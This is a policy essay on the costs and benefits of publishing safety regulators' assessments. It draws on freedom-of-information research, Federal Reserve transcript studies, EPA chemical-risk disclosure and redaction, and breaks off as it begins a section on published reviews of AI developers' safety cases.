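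Fear of lawsuits can also improve a document. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) compared companies at high and low risk of shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2010. Describing risks in annual reports was mostly voluntary until the end of 2005. During that time, the high-risk companies wrote more about their risks, revised the text more from year to year, and used more readable language. Investors could also learn more from their disclosures about how risky the shares would be. Once the SEC made disclosure compulsory, the low-risk companies caught up. Vague wording also doesn't reliably protect a company. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (McClane, 2019) found that standard text in share offerings was associated with higher costs for the company and could itself attract lawsuits.

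In safety regulation, this research applies best to licensees and AI developers that publish their own safety cases, because somebody might sue them over what they wrote. An inspector who writes an assessment probably has more to fear from a newspaper or a public inquiry than from a court.

### What British officials wrote down

The Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2005, lets anyone ask a British public body for its records. Ministers and officials feared a chilling effect, in which people would record less because they expected their records to become public. The term can also describe something close to defensive writing. Ben Worthy, a political scientist who studied the Act at University College London (UCL), told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it also covers records written "in a very anodyne form", according to openparliament.ca.

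*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) combined interviews with a survey of requesters, an analysis of press coverage and a review of legal rulings. Robert Hazell later summarised the findings for a government review, as recorded in the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015). UCL had interviewed 100 people about central government and another 20 for a project on policy-making, and he had not found strong evidence that the Act directly caused a chilling effect. Record-keeping had got worse, partly because of shrinking budgets and the move to electronic records. Ministers strongly believed that there was a chilling effect, but officials were more relaxed because they knew that any one piece of advice was unlikely to be requested.

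*Policy in the age of FOI* (Rosenbaum, 2009) quotes two officials from the smaller project who reacted in opposite ways. One took "much more care" to make the record accurate and complete. The other worried about pressure groups and had told staff to "minimise what we write down and minimise what we keep". UCL also told MPs that the quality of advice had not suffered but that written records might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice, according to Kingsley Napley's *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*. Defensive writing would produce this gap, but so would a shortage of time. Parliament's Justice Committee could not conclude "with any certainty" that the Act had caused a chilling effect, according to Democratic Audit's *The Government’s Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion towards damage* (2015).

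Interviews are a weak way to detect this behaviour. An official who leaves things out has a reason not to admit it, and nobody can compare the records with the ones officials would have written without the Act. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, adds that departments have not made noticeably more use of the exemptions that protect internal advice. But if officials had stopped writing frank advice, departments would have less of it to withhold, so steady use of the exemptions is weak evidence that officials still write it. Deliberate omission has certainly happened. Worthy mentions an inquiry into a renewable heating scheme in Northern Ireland, which found that people had purposely kept no records of some meetings to frustrate requests.

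The Department of Health's risk register, its internal list of what might go wrong, is closer to a safety assessment. A Labour health minister refused to publish the register because publication would probably reduce the "detail and utility of its contents". In 2012, in opposition, he demanded that the new government release its register for a reorganisation of the health service, as Rosenbaum recounts. His first argument may still have been right, but his change of mind is a good reason not to rely on politicians' predictions about defensive writing.

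The UCL findings are only moderately reassuring about published assessments, because most internal papers are never released, whereas an ONR inspector can expect every project assessment report to be public. But the inspector knows this before starting and can put rougher thoughts in the working papers, provided that ONR doesn't publish those too.

### Whether assessors reason more carefully

An assessor who has to publish reasons may notice that some of them are bad. The inspector in the generator example could respond to publication by dropping her guess about motives and making the rest of her case stronger:

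> The generator failed to start in 3 of 40 tests. The safety case assumes 1 failure in 100, which would make so many failures very unlikely. We do not accept the claim, and we advise against restarting the reactor until the licensee has replaced the starter motor. We did not examine the other generator.

This version is better than both earlier ones and easier to defend in public. Vague wording protects an author against a complaint from the company, but it looks terrible after an accident, when she will have to explain to an inquiry why she didn't mention the figures.

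Worthy reports that freedom of information made civil servants more serious about keeping records, and that they expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. This suggests that openness can produce fuller records, but the evidence relies on officials' accounts of themselves, and a fuller record can still contain poor reasoning. In its published reports on Sizewell C, ONR named the fault in the shareholder agreement and listed the issues that remained open, which shows that a published assessment can be candid. It is unknown whether the inspectors would have been blunter in private.

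In the best before-and-after comparison of regulators' own documents, however, American bank regulators' enforcement orders became longer, more standardised and harder to read once the regulators had to publish them. Publication may not be the only cause, since the regulators also gained new powers, which perhaps gave them more to write about. Banks can also fight enforcement orders in court, so bank regulators have more reason than nuclear inspectors to reuse tested wording.

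Defensive wording did not stop the bank regulators from becoming stricter. Depositors could learn most of what they needed from the fact that a bank had received an order. But outside engineers reading a safety assessment need the test results and the assumptions behind the decision, which defensive writing is likely to remove first.

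## Whether publication silences frank discussion

An inspector can include a doubt in an assessment only if someone raises it. Many doubts come from the licensee's engineers, who know which calculations rely on old tests and which repairs they never fully trusted. ONR's inspectors examine only a sample of the evidence, so they depend on the licensee to tell them about weaknesses elsewhere. Other doubts come from within the regulator, when someone disagrees with the lead assessor. Defensive writing hides doubts from readers, but a chilling effect on discussion is worse because the people making the decision never hear the doubts.

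Suppose a licensee suspects that a weld is weak. If it tells the regulator now, it will spend £1 million on extra analysis but save £2 million by repairing the weld before other equipment gets in the way, a net gain of £1 million. But if it also expects the news to become public and to cost £3 million through delays and lost investor confidence, it does better to keep quiet. Legal reporting duties can't easily prevent this, because they work better for cracks a company has found than for an engineer's hunch.

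Inspectors have less money at stake, but they still have reputations to protect. In the American dispute over emergency core cooling, the public learned of the doubts of two AEC specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, only because the AEC disclosed their memos. Had the two men expected that, they might have written more cautiously or not at all, and disclosure would then have revealed little.

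### Why a watched expert hides a doubt

Experts may suppress a doubt even if nobody would punish them for voicing it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who doesn't know their own ability and wants only to appear able. Its abstract numerical example is easy to adapt to inspectors.

Suppose good inspectors carry out 40 pump inspections and poor inspectors carry out another 40, and in each group 20 of the pumps are sound and 20 are faulty. The good inspectors recognise every sound pump, while the poor ones guess and so suspect a fault in half of them. Real faults are subtle, and both groups notice only half of them.

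Inspectors suspect a fault 30 times in total and are right 20 times, so a suspicion is well worth reporting. But suppose the public sees each verdict and later learns whether the pump was faulty. If inspectors report honestly, the public can work out how likely each inspector is to be good.

| Verdict | Truth | Inspections | Made by good inspectors | Chance that the inspector is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
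| Sound | Sound | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Sound | Faulty | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Faulty | Faulty | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Faulty | Sound | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Whatever the truth, an inspector who said "sound" looks at least as good as one who said "faulty", because only poor inspectors raise false alarms. An inspector who suspects a fault can expect the public to put their chance of being good at 33 per cent if they report it and 56 per cent if they don't. Inspectors therefore stop reporting the faults they suspect. If they call every pump sound, they are right 40 times instead of 50, and nobody repairs a faulty pump. The public also can't learn which inspectors are good, since they all give the same verdict.

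Now suppose the public learns only whether each verdict was right. It will put the chance that an inspector is good at 60 per cent if the verdict was right and 33 per cent if it was wrong. (Prat prints 40 per cent for the second figure, but his assumptions give 33.) Inspectors now improve their reputations by being right, so they report what they suspect.

In Prat's model, observing how an expert's verdict turns out (the "consequence") helps, but observing the verdict itself (the "action") can do harm. The harm arises only when one verdict is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good inspectors noticed at least three quarters of the real faults, honest reporting would survive publication, and the public would learn more from seeing the verdicts. Publishing verdicts is therefore safer in a profession that admires people for finding faults than in one that mainly remembers their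 false alarms.

He also shows that letting people see an action is safer when they are more likely to learn its consequence, because only the fear of being proved wrong deters conformity. He concludes that officials should not reveal an action before its consequences are known, and notes that more than 30 countries with open-government codes all allow some secrecy while a decision is being made.

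This advice is hard to follow in safety regulation. If a regulator wrongly accepts a safety case, the consequence might be an accident 30 years later, or no accident at all. Waiting to find out would defeat the purpose of publishing the assessment, which is to let outsiders catch the mistake before it causes an accident. A regulator can see some consequences sooner by ordering tests, as FANC did when it made Electrabel check its scanner against a block of flawed steel.

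Judging experts by consequences can also lead to worse decisions when one kind of error costs more than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. Suppose a valve has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, a missed fault costs £100 million and an unnecessary replacement costs £1 million. On average, leaving the valve in place costs £10 million, while replacing it wastes only £0.9 million. But the valve will turn out to be sound nine times in ten, so an inspector who wants a good record of predictions will leave it in place. Safety regulators make many decisions of this kind, so outsiders should judge them by whether a precaution was reasonable at the time.

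The inspectors in Prat's model are also unsure of their own ability. Other economists have shown that experts who know how good they are may instead exaggerate their disagreement to look clever, so in theory publicity could produce either too little dissent or too much.

### The transcripts that nobody expected to read

The best measurements come from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. It has 19 members when full: seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and 12 presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All of them speak at its meetings, but only 12 vote. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes.

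In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts of meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later did the same for new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the old transcripts survived, researchers could test his prediction by comparing what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

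The committee's published votes understated how much its members disagreed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed aloud with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. By her corrected figures, non-voting members disagreed 19.3 per cent of the time. Voting members disagreed 11.8 per cent of the time but officially dissented only 7.5 per cent of the time. A safety regulator that publishes a single agreed conclusion can hide disagreement in the same way.

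*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) covered the same period and found that members became less willing to disagree aloud after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found the effect both for interest rates and for the committee's signal about which way rates might move next.

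Meade and Stasavage checked this result against members' votes, which the Federal Reserve had published all along. The new policy should therefore have changed what members said but not how they voted, and the study found this pattern. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. The lack of change in voting makes it less likely that members had simply come to agree with Greenspan, since they would then have dissented less in their votes too.

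*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the size of the effect from 5,570 individual recommendations made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. A member counted as disagreeing if the rate they wanted differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. Publicity reduced this by about 10 percentage points, and reduced the presidents' rate of disagreement by about 4 points.

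### More homework and less argument

Less dissent is bad for a committee only if its members have something useful to say. Publicity might also make them prepare better, so that they know more even if they argue less. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both effects. (This is the same Andrea Prat who wrote the model.)

They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the economy, after weeks of preparation. They then discuss where to set interest rates, and have to react to Greenspan's proposal and to each other. Better preparation should show up mostly in the first part and conformity mostly in the second.

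Hansen and colleagues counted words, questions, statements and numbers, and used a computer program to sort the language into 40 topics. Each topic is a group of words that tend to occur together, such as those about inflation or financial markets, and the program estimates how much time each speaker spends on each topic. They then picked the topics that best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan.

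In the four years after the change, members used 45 per cent more numbers in the policy discussion than in the four years before. They spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. They were apparently reading out longer speeches and interrupting each other less, much as Greenspan had feared.

But the economy also changed after 1993, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience in the Federal Reserve. Newcomers have more to prove, so publicity should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy or the editing should affect everyone. The table shows how newcomers changed compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

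| | State of the economy | Interest rate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted agreement with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

When newcomers had time to prepare, they brought more data and raised topics that their colleagues did not, but in debate they spoke up less often and stayed closer to the rest of the committee. Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found no similar pattern, so the differences between newcomers and veterans probably did not begin before the actual change.

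The evidence of conformity is weaker than the evidence of preparation. The 3.5 per cent is small, and it is a prediction based on which topics members discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded record of who disagreed with Greenspan, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans, although the estimate pointed the same way. The fall in the number of questions worries me more than the small rise in agreement would worry anyone,

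 because a question is often how a doubt first comes up.

To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues scored each member's influence by how much other members, especially influential ones, later took up the same topics. After 1993, newcomers gained influence over the committee and over Greenspan. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

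That conclusion needs some caution, because a newcomer who guesses what Greenspan will talk about next and mentions it first would look influential on this measure, even if the remark taught Greenspan nothing. The results within a single meeting are more convincing. Newcomers gained influence over the policy discussion through what they had said about the economy, even though they had become less like their colleagues in that part of the meeting. Even so, others taking up a newcomer's topic doesn't mean that the decision improved.

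### Whether the committee's advice improved

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the advice itself. In their model, the economy needs either higher or lower interest rates, and each member gets an imperfect signal of which it needs. Members differ in how much they know, how much they care about their reputations and whether they lean towards higher or lower rates. The researchers estimated these traits from members' recommendations, then calculated how often each member would be right with and without publicity.

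They found that publicity made a correct recommendation more likely overall. Members who habitually favoured high or low rates moderated their views to look like unbiased experts, and this outweighed the harm from conformity and similar distortions. Inspectors may have similar habits, and publication could restrain those who always want another test as well as those who always trust the company.

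This is encouraging, but recommendations count as correct only by the model's definition, and nobody checked them against what would have happened to the economy. The overall result also gives both kinds of error equal weight. Iaryczower and colleagues found that publicity generally improved recommendations in recessions but made them worse in booms. A safety regulator could not accept such a trade-off so easily. If publication led inspectors to order fewer unnecessary repairs but miss more real faults, they might be right more often and still leave the public less safe.

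Publicity also made regional presidents respond more to unemployment in their own districts, which suggests that officials try to please the people whose opinion matters to them. Inspectors might want to please the public, but also companies that could one day offer them a job. Publishing individual inspectors' opinions would show those companies which inspectors had been strict.

Some of the missing disagreement may have moved into private conversations. According to Laurence Meyer, a former governor, Greenspan used to visit each governor privately in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If members settle their differences in such conversations, the transcript will show agreement even though they argued. Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out, so these visits don't explain their findings. But any regulator that starts recording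 its meetings should expect some of the argument to happen outside them.

People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to publicity. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) found that committee members who dissented had much less influence on policy at later meetings. An inspector who has seen colleagues lose influence this way may hold back even in a completely confidential review, so keeping assessments secret would not help.

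The Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee is a useful comparison because its members, like inspectors, are specialists who make judgements under uncertainty and care what their peers think. But the committee's transcripts record who said what, almost word for word. Publishing them is process transparency, and the results are a reason not to publish recordings of inspectors' meetings. A regulator can publish an assessment that gives its reasons and any serious disagreement without naming who first raised each point. Inspectors would then have less to fear than the committee's members did, though their managers might still prefer the assessment to show consensus.

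The comparison is even weaker evidence about licensees, since no regulated company takes part in the committee's meetings. A licensee that voices a doubt may risk its permission to operate, which is more serious than the embarrassment a governor risks five years later. ONR also often publishes much sooner than that. The chilling effect on companies could therefore be larger than any found in the Federal Reserve studies.

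### Nuclear regulators who meet in public

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires the commissions that run many federal agencies to deliberate in public unless an exemption applies. It covers the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Three of them make a quorum, so three commissioners can't meet privately to work out how to decide a case without an exemption.

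David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas reviewed the Act in 1984 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They found that commissioners were making fewer decisions as a group and relying more on one-to-one conversations, their staff and written votes. In 1995 a special committee of the Conference also concluded that the Act was discouraging real discussion among commissioners. It proposed a trial in which they could talk privately if they published a summary afterwards.

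These reviews relied heavily on what commissioners and officials said about their own behaviour, and officials who dislike open meetings have a reason to exaggerate the harm. The reviews had nothing like the Federal Reserve's secret transcripts to check these accounts against, but the accounts fit what happened there, where members read out longer statements and asked fewer questions.

The NRC evidently agreed that the problem was real. In 1985 it adopted a narrower definition of a meeting, which would let commissioners hold general, exploratory discussions in private, but it did not start using it until 1999. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the new definition in court and lost in 2000.

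Commissioners who have made up their minds can disagree in public and may even gain from doing so. In 2012 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia because he wanted a binding commitment that the company would make the safety improvements that followed the Fukushima disaster. But assessors need to ask tentative questions early in a review, and those are harder to ask in front of an audience.

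Commissioners are political appointees who mostly decide questions their staff have already studied, so the Act is a poor guide to how inspectors talk to each other. We also can't learn from it how a licensee behaves when the public is listening.

Japan comes closer to that situation. Its Nuclear Regulation Authority, founded in 2012 after Fukushima, questions power companies about their safety cases in meetings that anyone can watch online. Critics complain that these meetings have become formal, with companies presenting prepared answers after going through the details with the authority's staff in separate hearings. In 2020 the Mainichi newspaper reported that senior officials had met privately in 2018 to discuss how to handle the volcanic ash risk at Kansai Electric's plants, before the authority took up the question in public. The authority denied that the officials had made the decision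 there. Even if that is true, the dispute shows how hard it is to keep all the important discussion in public. But a formal public meeting still lets outsiders hear the company commit to an answer, which they can check later.

### Keeping criticism private while the company fixes the problem

American audit regulation offers a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, however, criticism of a firm's quality control, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors, stays private if the firm deals with it to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish it.

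Suppose fixing a weakness would cost a firm $4 million, and public criticism would cost it $10 million in lost business. If the regulator always publishes the criticism immediately, the firm suffers most of that loss whether or not it fixes the weakness. If the regulator never publishes, the firm can save $4 million by doing nothing. Under the PCAOB's rule, the firm saves $6 million by fixing the weakness. It also has less reason to hide the weakness from inspectors, because it can admit the weakness, fix it and avoid publicity.

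The PCAOB has carried out this threat, though slowly. In October 2011 it published quality control criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had completed more than three years earlier, in 2008. This was the first time it had done so to one of the four largest audit firms. One criticism was that Deloitte's auditors tended to rely too much on what clients' managers told them.

Albert Nagy, an accounting researcher, found in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) that audit firms lost significant market share after the release of criticisms they had failed to fix within a year. Clients evidently learned something from the criticism, or at least worried that others would. Firms therefore have a reason to fear publication, but this doesn't show that the fear improves audits. Firms that leave a known problem unfixed for a year may also be losing clients for other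 reasons.

An audit firm under inspection is in much the same position as a licensee discussing its safety case. It knows more than the inspectors do, its cooperation saves them a great deal of time, and it stands to lose from what they write. But people who live near a reactor can't move away as easily as unhappy clients can change auditors. Delay is also more dangerous at a reactor, because a faulty cooling system might not be safe to run for even 12 days, whereas poor training at an audit firm may do little damage in 12 months.

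The rule also leaves the regulator to decide in private whether the company has fixed the problem. A captured regulator could accept a weak repair, and outsiders would never know about the problem. A safety regulator could reduce this danger by publishing each problem and the evidence for its repair once the company has fixed it. The company would lose some of its reward for acting quickly, but it could at least announce the problem and the solution together.

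Such a rule would suit doubts that a licensee raises early, while there is still time to investigate and nothing dangerous is running, but not a fault that affects whether the regulator should give consent now. If ONR had kept its objection to Sizewell C's shareholder agreement private while the company rewrote the agreement, the public would have seen a licence delayed for two years without knowing one of the main reasons.

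## Costs of redaction, lost secrets and security risks

Publication would still have drawbacks even if inspectors and licensees spoke as freely as before. Staff have to review each document and remove what should stay secret, which takes time and can delay its release. If they remove too little, a rival might learn a commercial secret, or an attacker might learn how to damage the plant. Most of these drawbacks are smaller when a regulator publishes only its assessment.

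| Cost | Who bears it | Publishing the safety case | Publishing only the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time and delay | The regulator and the licensee, plus the public if documents come out too late | High, because a safety case can run to hundreds of pages | Low, because inspectors can write with publication in mind |
| Commercial secrets | The licensee and its suppliers | High, because the argument depends on design details | Low, because inspectors can usually leave the details out |
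| Help to attackers | People who live or work near the plant, and the licensee | High, because a safety case explains how the plant could fail | Moderate, because an assessment can point to unrepaired weaknesses |

If an engineer, a lawyer and a security officer each checked ten pages an hour, together they would spend 180 hours on a 600-page safety case, but only 15 on a 50-page assessment. This work needn't delay the plant, since the regulator can give consent first and publish later, but then outsiders can't object before the decision.

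When a company loses a commercial secret, its rivals gain part of what it loses, so society loses less than the company does. If a rival copies a safer valve, the public benefits. But a company that expects rivals to copy its valve may spend less on developing one, or describe it so vaguely in the safety case that inspectors can't judge it. Publishing an assessment mostly avoids this problem, because an inspector can report how many times the company tested the valve and how often it failed without printing the drawings.

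Security is a harder problem, because an assessment may be more useful to an attacker, page for page, than the safety case itself. It contains less detail, but it singles out the problems that the company hasn't fixed. This matters little before a plant is built, because nobody can yet exploit a flaw such as missing turbine protection. At a working plant, the regulator might have to withhold a passage describing such a flaw until the company has fixed it.

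### Chemical accident scenarios in the United States

The American government explicitly weighed safety against security when it decided who could read the worst-case scenarios in chemical companies' risk management plans. EPA first planned to put the complete plans online, but dropped the scenarios after others warned that terrorists could use a searchable database to choose targets. Freedom of information law might still have forced EPA to release the scenarios electronically. In August 1999 Congress temporarily exempted them from that law and ordered two assessments. EPA would study whether disclosure made companies safer, and the Department of Justice would study whether posting the scenarios online made attacks more likely.

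The public had never had wide access to off-site consequence analyses, so EPA could not observe the effect of such access. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) relies largely on what people had done with other hazard information. The main example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that companies emit. Reported emissions had fallen by 43 per cent since 1988, while industrial production had risen by 28 per cent. EPA acknowledged other factors had probably contributed, but thought bad publicity had pushed some plants to cut their emissions.

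EPA concluded that disclosing the scenarios would probably lead to significantly fewer and less severe accidents, though it could not say how many fewer. In the five years to mid-1999, the plants covered by the programme reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300.

The comparison with toxic emissions is only partly convincing. A company that cuts its emissions can report a lower figure the next year. It can also shrink its worst-case scenario by storing less of a chemical or switching to a safer one. But the scenarios ignore likelihood, so a company that halved the chance of an accident through better maintenance would still report the same worst case. EPA also had a stake in whether disclosure worked, because its 1996 rules relied partly on public disclosure to make companies careful, instead of imposing new requirements for specific safety measures.

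The Department of Justice (2000) looked at trends in terrorism at home and abroad, and at terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction, and concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause an industrial chemical release was "real and credible". The scenarios would add to that risk by offering "one-stop shopping" for targets among 15,000 plants. The department considered online access the most dangerous kind because people could use it anonymously. It also worried about any form of access that made the scenarios easy to copy and post online.

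EPA had noted that skilled people could fairly easily estimate the scenarios from public data and models, but that the general public was unlikely to try. Secrecy would therefore hinder a capable attacker less than it would an ordinary resident. Even so, working out one scenario is much easier than working out thousands to find the deadliest, so the department's point about one-stop shopping is still reasonable.

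### How the government combined the two assessments

Neither conclusion came with a number that officials could compare with the other. The reported accidents killed between six and seven people a year. If putting the scenarios online would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would have saved roughly 0.66 lives a year. An attack that killed 1,000 people would cancel out that benefit if online access raised the yearly chance of such an attack by only 1 in 1,500. Nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack that precisely, so the decision to put the scenarios online depends mostly on how cautious officials want to be about very rare disasters.

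EPA and the Department of Justice were fairly cautious. Their *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a summary of the final rule, points out that one successful attack could do more harm than many accidents. The rule kept the sensitive parts of the scenarios off the internet. It also created the address-checking service and the reading rooms, where visitors had to show identification and could look up only ten plants a month, not counting plants whose accidents could affect the area where they lived or worked.

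These limits make it hard to collect the scenarios in bulk. At ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000. This hinders an attacker looking for the best target and, equally, a reporter who wants to rank the plants in a state. EPA had expected such comparisons to put pressure on companies.

EPA had also warned in its own assessment that people rarely asked for paper records. Local emergency committees received about 3,500 requests a year for information on hazardous chemicals, roughly one per committee, while Scorecard, a website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their emissions, had more than half a million page views a month. The low use of the reading rooms, about one visitor a month, was therefore predictable. The threat of punishment reduced access further. The 1999 law penalised officials only for wilfully disclosing the scenarios, but EPA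 found many unwilling even to obtain the data because they feared disclosing it by accident.

### The 2025 removal and the 2026 proposal

For years EPA restricted even the parts of the plans that the 1999 law allowed it to publish. Its policy has since changed direction several times. In 2017 it expanded companies' duty to inform the public, and in 2019 it withdrew some of the new requirements. EPA's *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule* (2019) cites security concerns and a finding by federal investigators that arson caused the fire and explosion in West, Texas, an event that had influenced the 2017 rule. The arson finding supports secrecy only if the arsonist used published information, which the finding alone doesn't show.

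In 2024, however, EPA widened public access. It required companies to answer requests for information from anyone who lived, worked or spent much time within six miles of a plant, and it launched the online tool that made most of the plans public, apart from the scenarios. EPA took the tool down about a year later, in April 2025, according to *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities, and Information* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026), a comment for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that monitors public access to environmental data.

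In February 2026 EPA proposed to bring back a weaker version of the online search tool. Under EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the tool would list each plant's regulated chemicals, accident history and emergency arrangements, but would have no map, and people could search only by county or plant name. Companies would no longer have to answer requests. EPA also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently.

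EPA gave two main reasons, cost and security. It estimated that the 2024 information requirements cost companies $12.8 million a year. Chernila and Pacenza divided this among the 11,510 registered plants and got $1,112 each, which they called negligible. The total is also small compared with the harm from accidents. In the late 1990s, accidents did more than $200 million of direct damage to plants a year, so the requirements would have covered their cost by preventing about 6 per cent of that damage, without counting deaths and injuries. Accidents have become less common since then, which raises that percentage, but prices have also risen, which lowers it.

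Cost is a poor argument for secrecy here. EPA already holds the plans, so it can publish them itself and spare companies the work of answering requests. Taking the tool offline would not save companies anything more.

EPA wrote that it was "not aware of any new data" linking disclosure of sensitive information to more crime or deliberate releases. It cited a 2021 study that found 84 deliberate attacks on chemical and petrochemical plants, but no terrorist attack on such a plant in North America since the 1970s. It also noted that the Toxics Release Inventory had been public without increasing security risks. Yet it proposed to remove the map and limit the search function for security reasons.

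The lack of attacks is weaker evidence that openness is safe than it looks, because the most sensitive information has been restricted since 2000. The restrictions may have prevented attacks, or nobody may have been planning any. Chernila and Pacenza are right that the Department of Justice's assessment is old and that EPA should not rely on it without new evidence. But they also want EPA to restore the full tool unless it has "irrefutable evidence" that doing so would put more people at risk than it would help. No agency could meet that standard for an event this rare.

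They also mention an explosion at Valero's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026. People could no longer look up the refinery's plan online, so neighbours lacked a convenient source of information when they needed it. The emergency services were better placed because officials could still register for access to the restricted data.

The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that EPA had received about 31,000 comments and was expected to issue a final rule late in the year. EPA had apparently not issued one by early December. J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date for a final rule under a related review of the programme, which may or may not be the same rule.

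The dispute is entirely about documents that companies write, so it is mainly a warning about publishing safety cases rather than regulators' assessments of them. A regulator could publish its opinion that a company had calculated its worst case correctly without revealing how far the gas would spread or how many people lived in its path.

### The UK's defence nuclear reports

Governments sometimes withhold the regulator's judgement too. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees the safety of Britain's nuclear submarines and weapons, and its annual reports used to be public. The Ministry of Defence told Parliament that it had stopped publishing them because it had judged that publication would affect national security. It also said that ministers still received independent assessments and that the programme as a whole met the required safety standards.

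The objection is that the public now has to take the ministry's word that its submarines are safe. The regulator is part of the ministry, so outside scrutiny matters more here than for a civil power station with an independent regulator. Earlier reports had warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff. A hostile navy might use such a warning to guess how many submarines Britain can keep at sea, so the ministry's reason is not absurd. But members of Parliament need the same warning to decide whether to pay for more engineers. The ministry could publish redacted reports or show the full ones to a parliamentary committee in private, and it did not explain in its answer why neither would work.

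### What redaction does to a safety argument

A redacted report can be much less useful than its length suggests. Consider a short argument about the pumps that cool a reactor:

1. The reactor has two emergency pumps, and either can cool it alone.
2. When it has power, each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts.
3. The pumps have separate power supplies and share no other equipment, so no single fault can stop both.
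4. Therefore, both pumps will fail together about once in 10,000 attempts.

A reader can check the conclusion by multiplying 1/100 by 1/100. This multiplication is correct only if the two failures are independent, which the third statement establishes. A security officer is most likely to remove the third statement, because an attacker could learn from it how the power supplies are arranged.

Without the redacted statement, the reader can still multiply the pumps' failure probabilities but can't tell whether that is the right calculation. Suppose the pumps share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts. The pumps would then fail together about 11 times in 10,000 attempts, 11 times as often as the safety case claims. The redacted argument would look the same whether or not they shared one. If the regulator doesn't mark the redaction, a careless reader may not notice that the argument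 needs the missing statement.

Redaction is more likely to break a longer argument. If a conclusion depends on 20 statements and the redactor has a 10 per cent chance of removing each one, all 20 will survive only 12 per cent of the time. In practice redaction isn't random, because security officers remove details of the most important protective equipment and companies have a reason to call an embarrassing passage commercially sensitive. A regulator can discourage this by making the company justify each redaction and by printing the type of reason (security, commercial or personal) in the gap.

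The regulator can also replace a secret with a less revealing statement. In the pump example, it could write that its inspectors had examined all the shared equipment and found that it would stop both pumps less than once in a million attempts. Readers could then check the arithmetic and see what they were taking on trust. A published assessment is especially valuable when much of the safety case is secret, because inspectors have seen the parts that readers can't.

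But readers would have to trust the regulator on the point they wanted to check. If the inspectors had missed a shared power cable, no outsider could discover it from the published documents. Someone independent of both the regulator and the company would have to read the redacted passages and report publicly on whether they support the conclusion. External reviewers can play this role when AI developers redact their risk reports.

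## What published reviews of AI safety cases have found

Outsiders have published detailed reviews of safety cases from two AI developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DeepMind's reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. Anthropic shared unpublished evidence with its reviewer, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The two sets of reviewers found mostly different kinds of faults.

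### Checking DeepMind's argument from public documents

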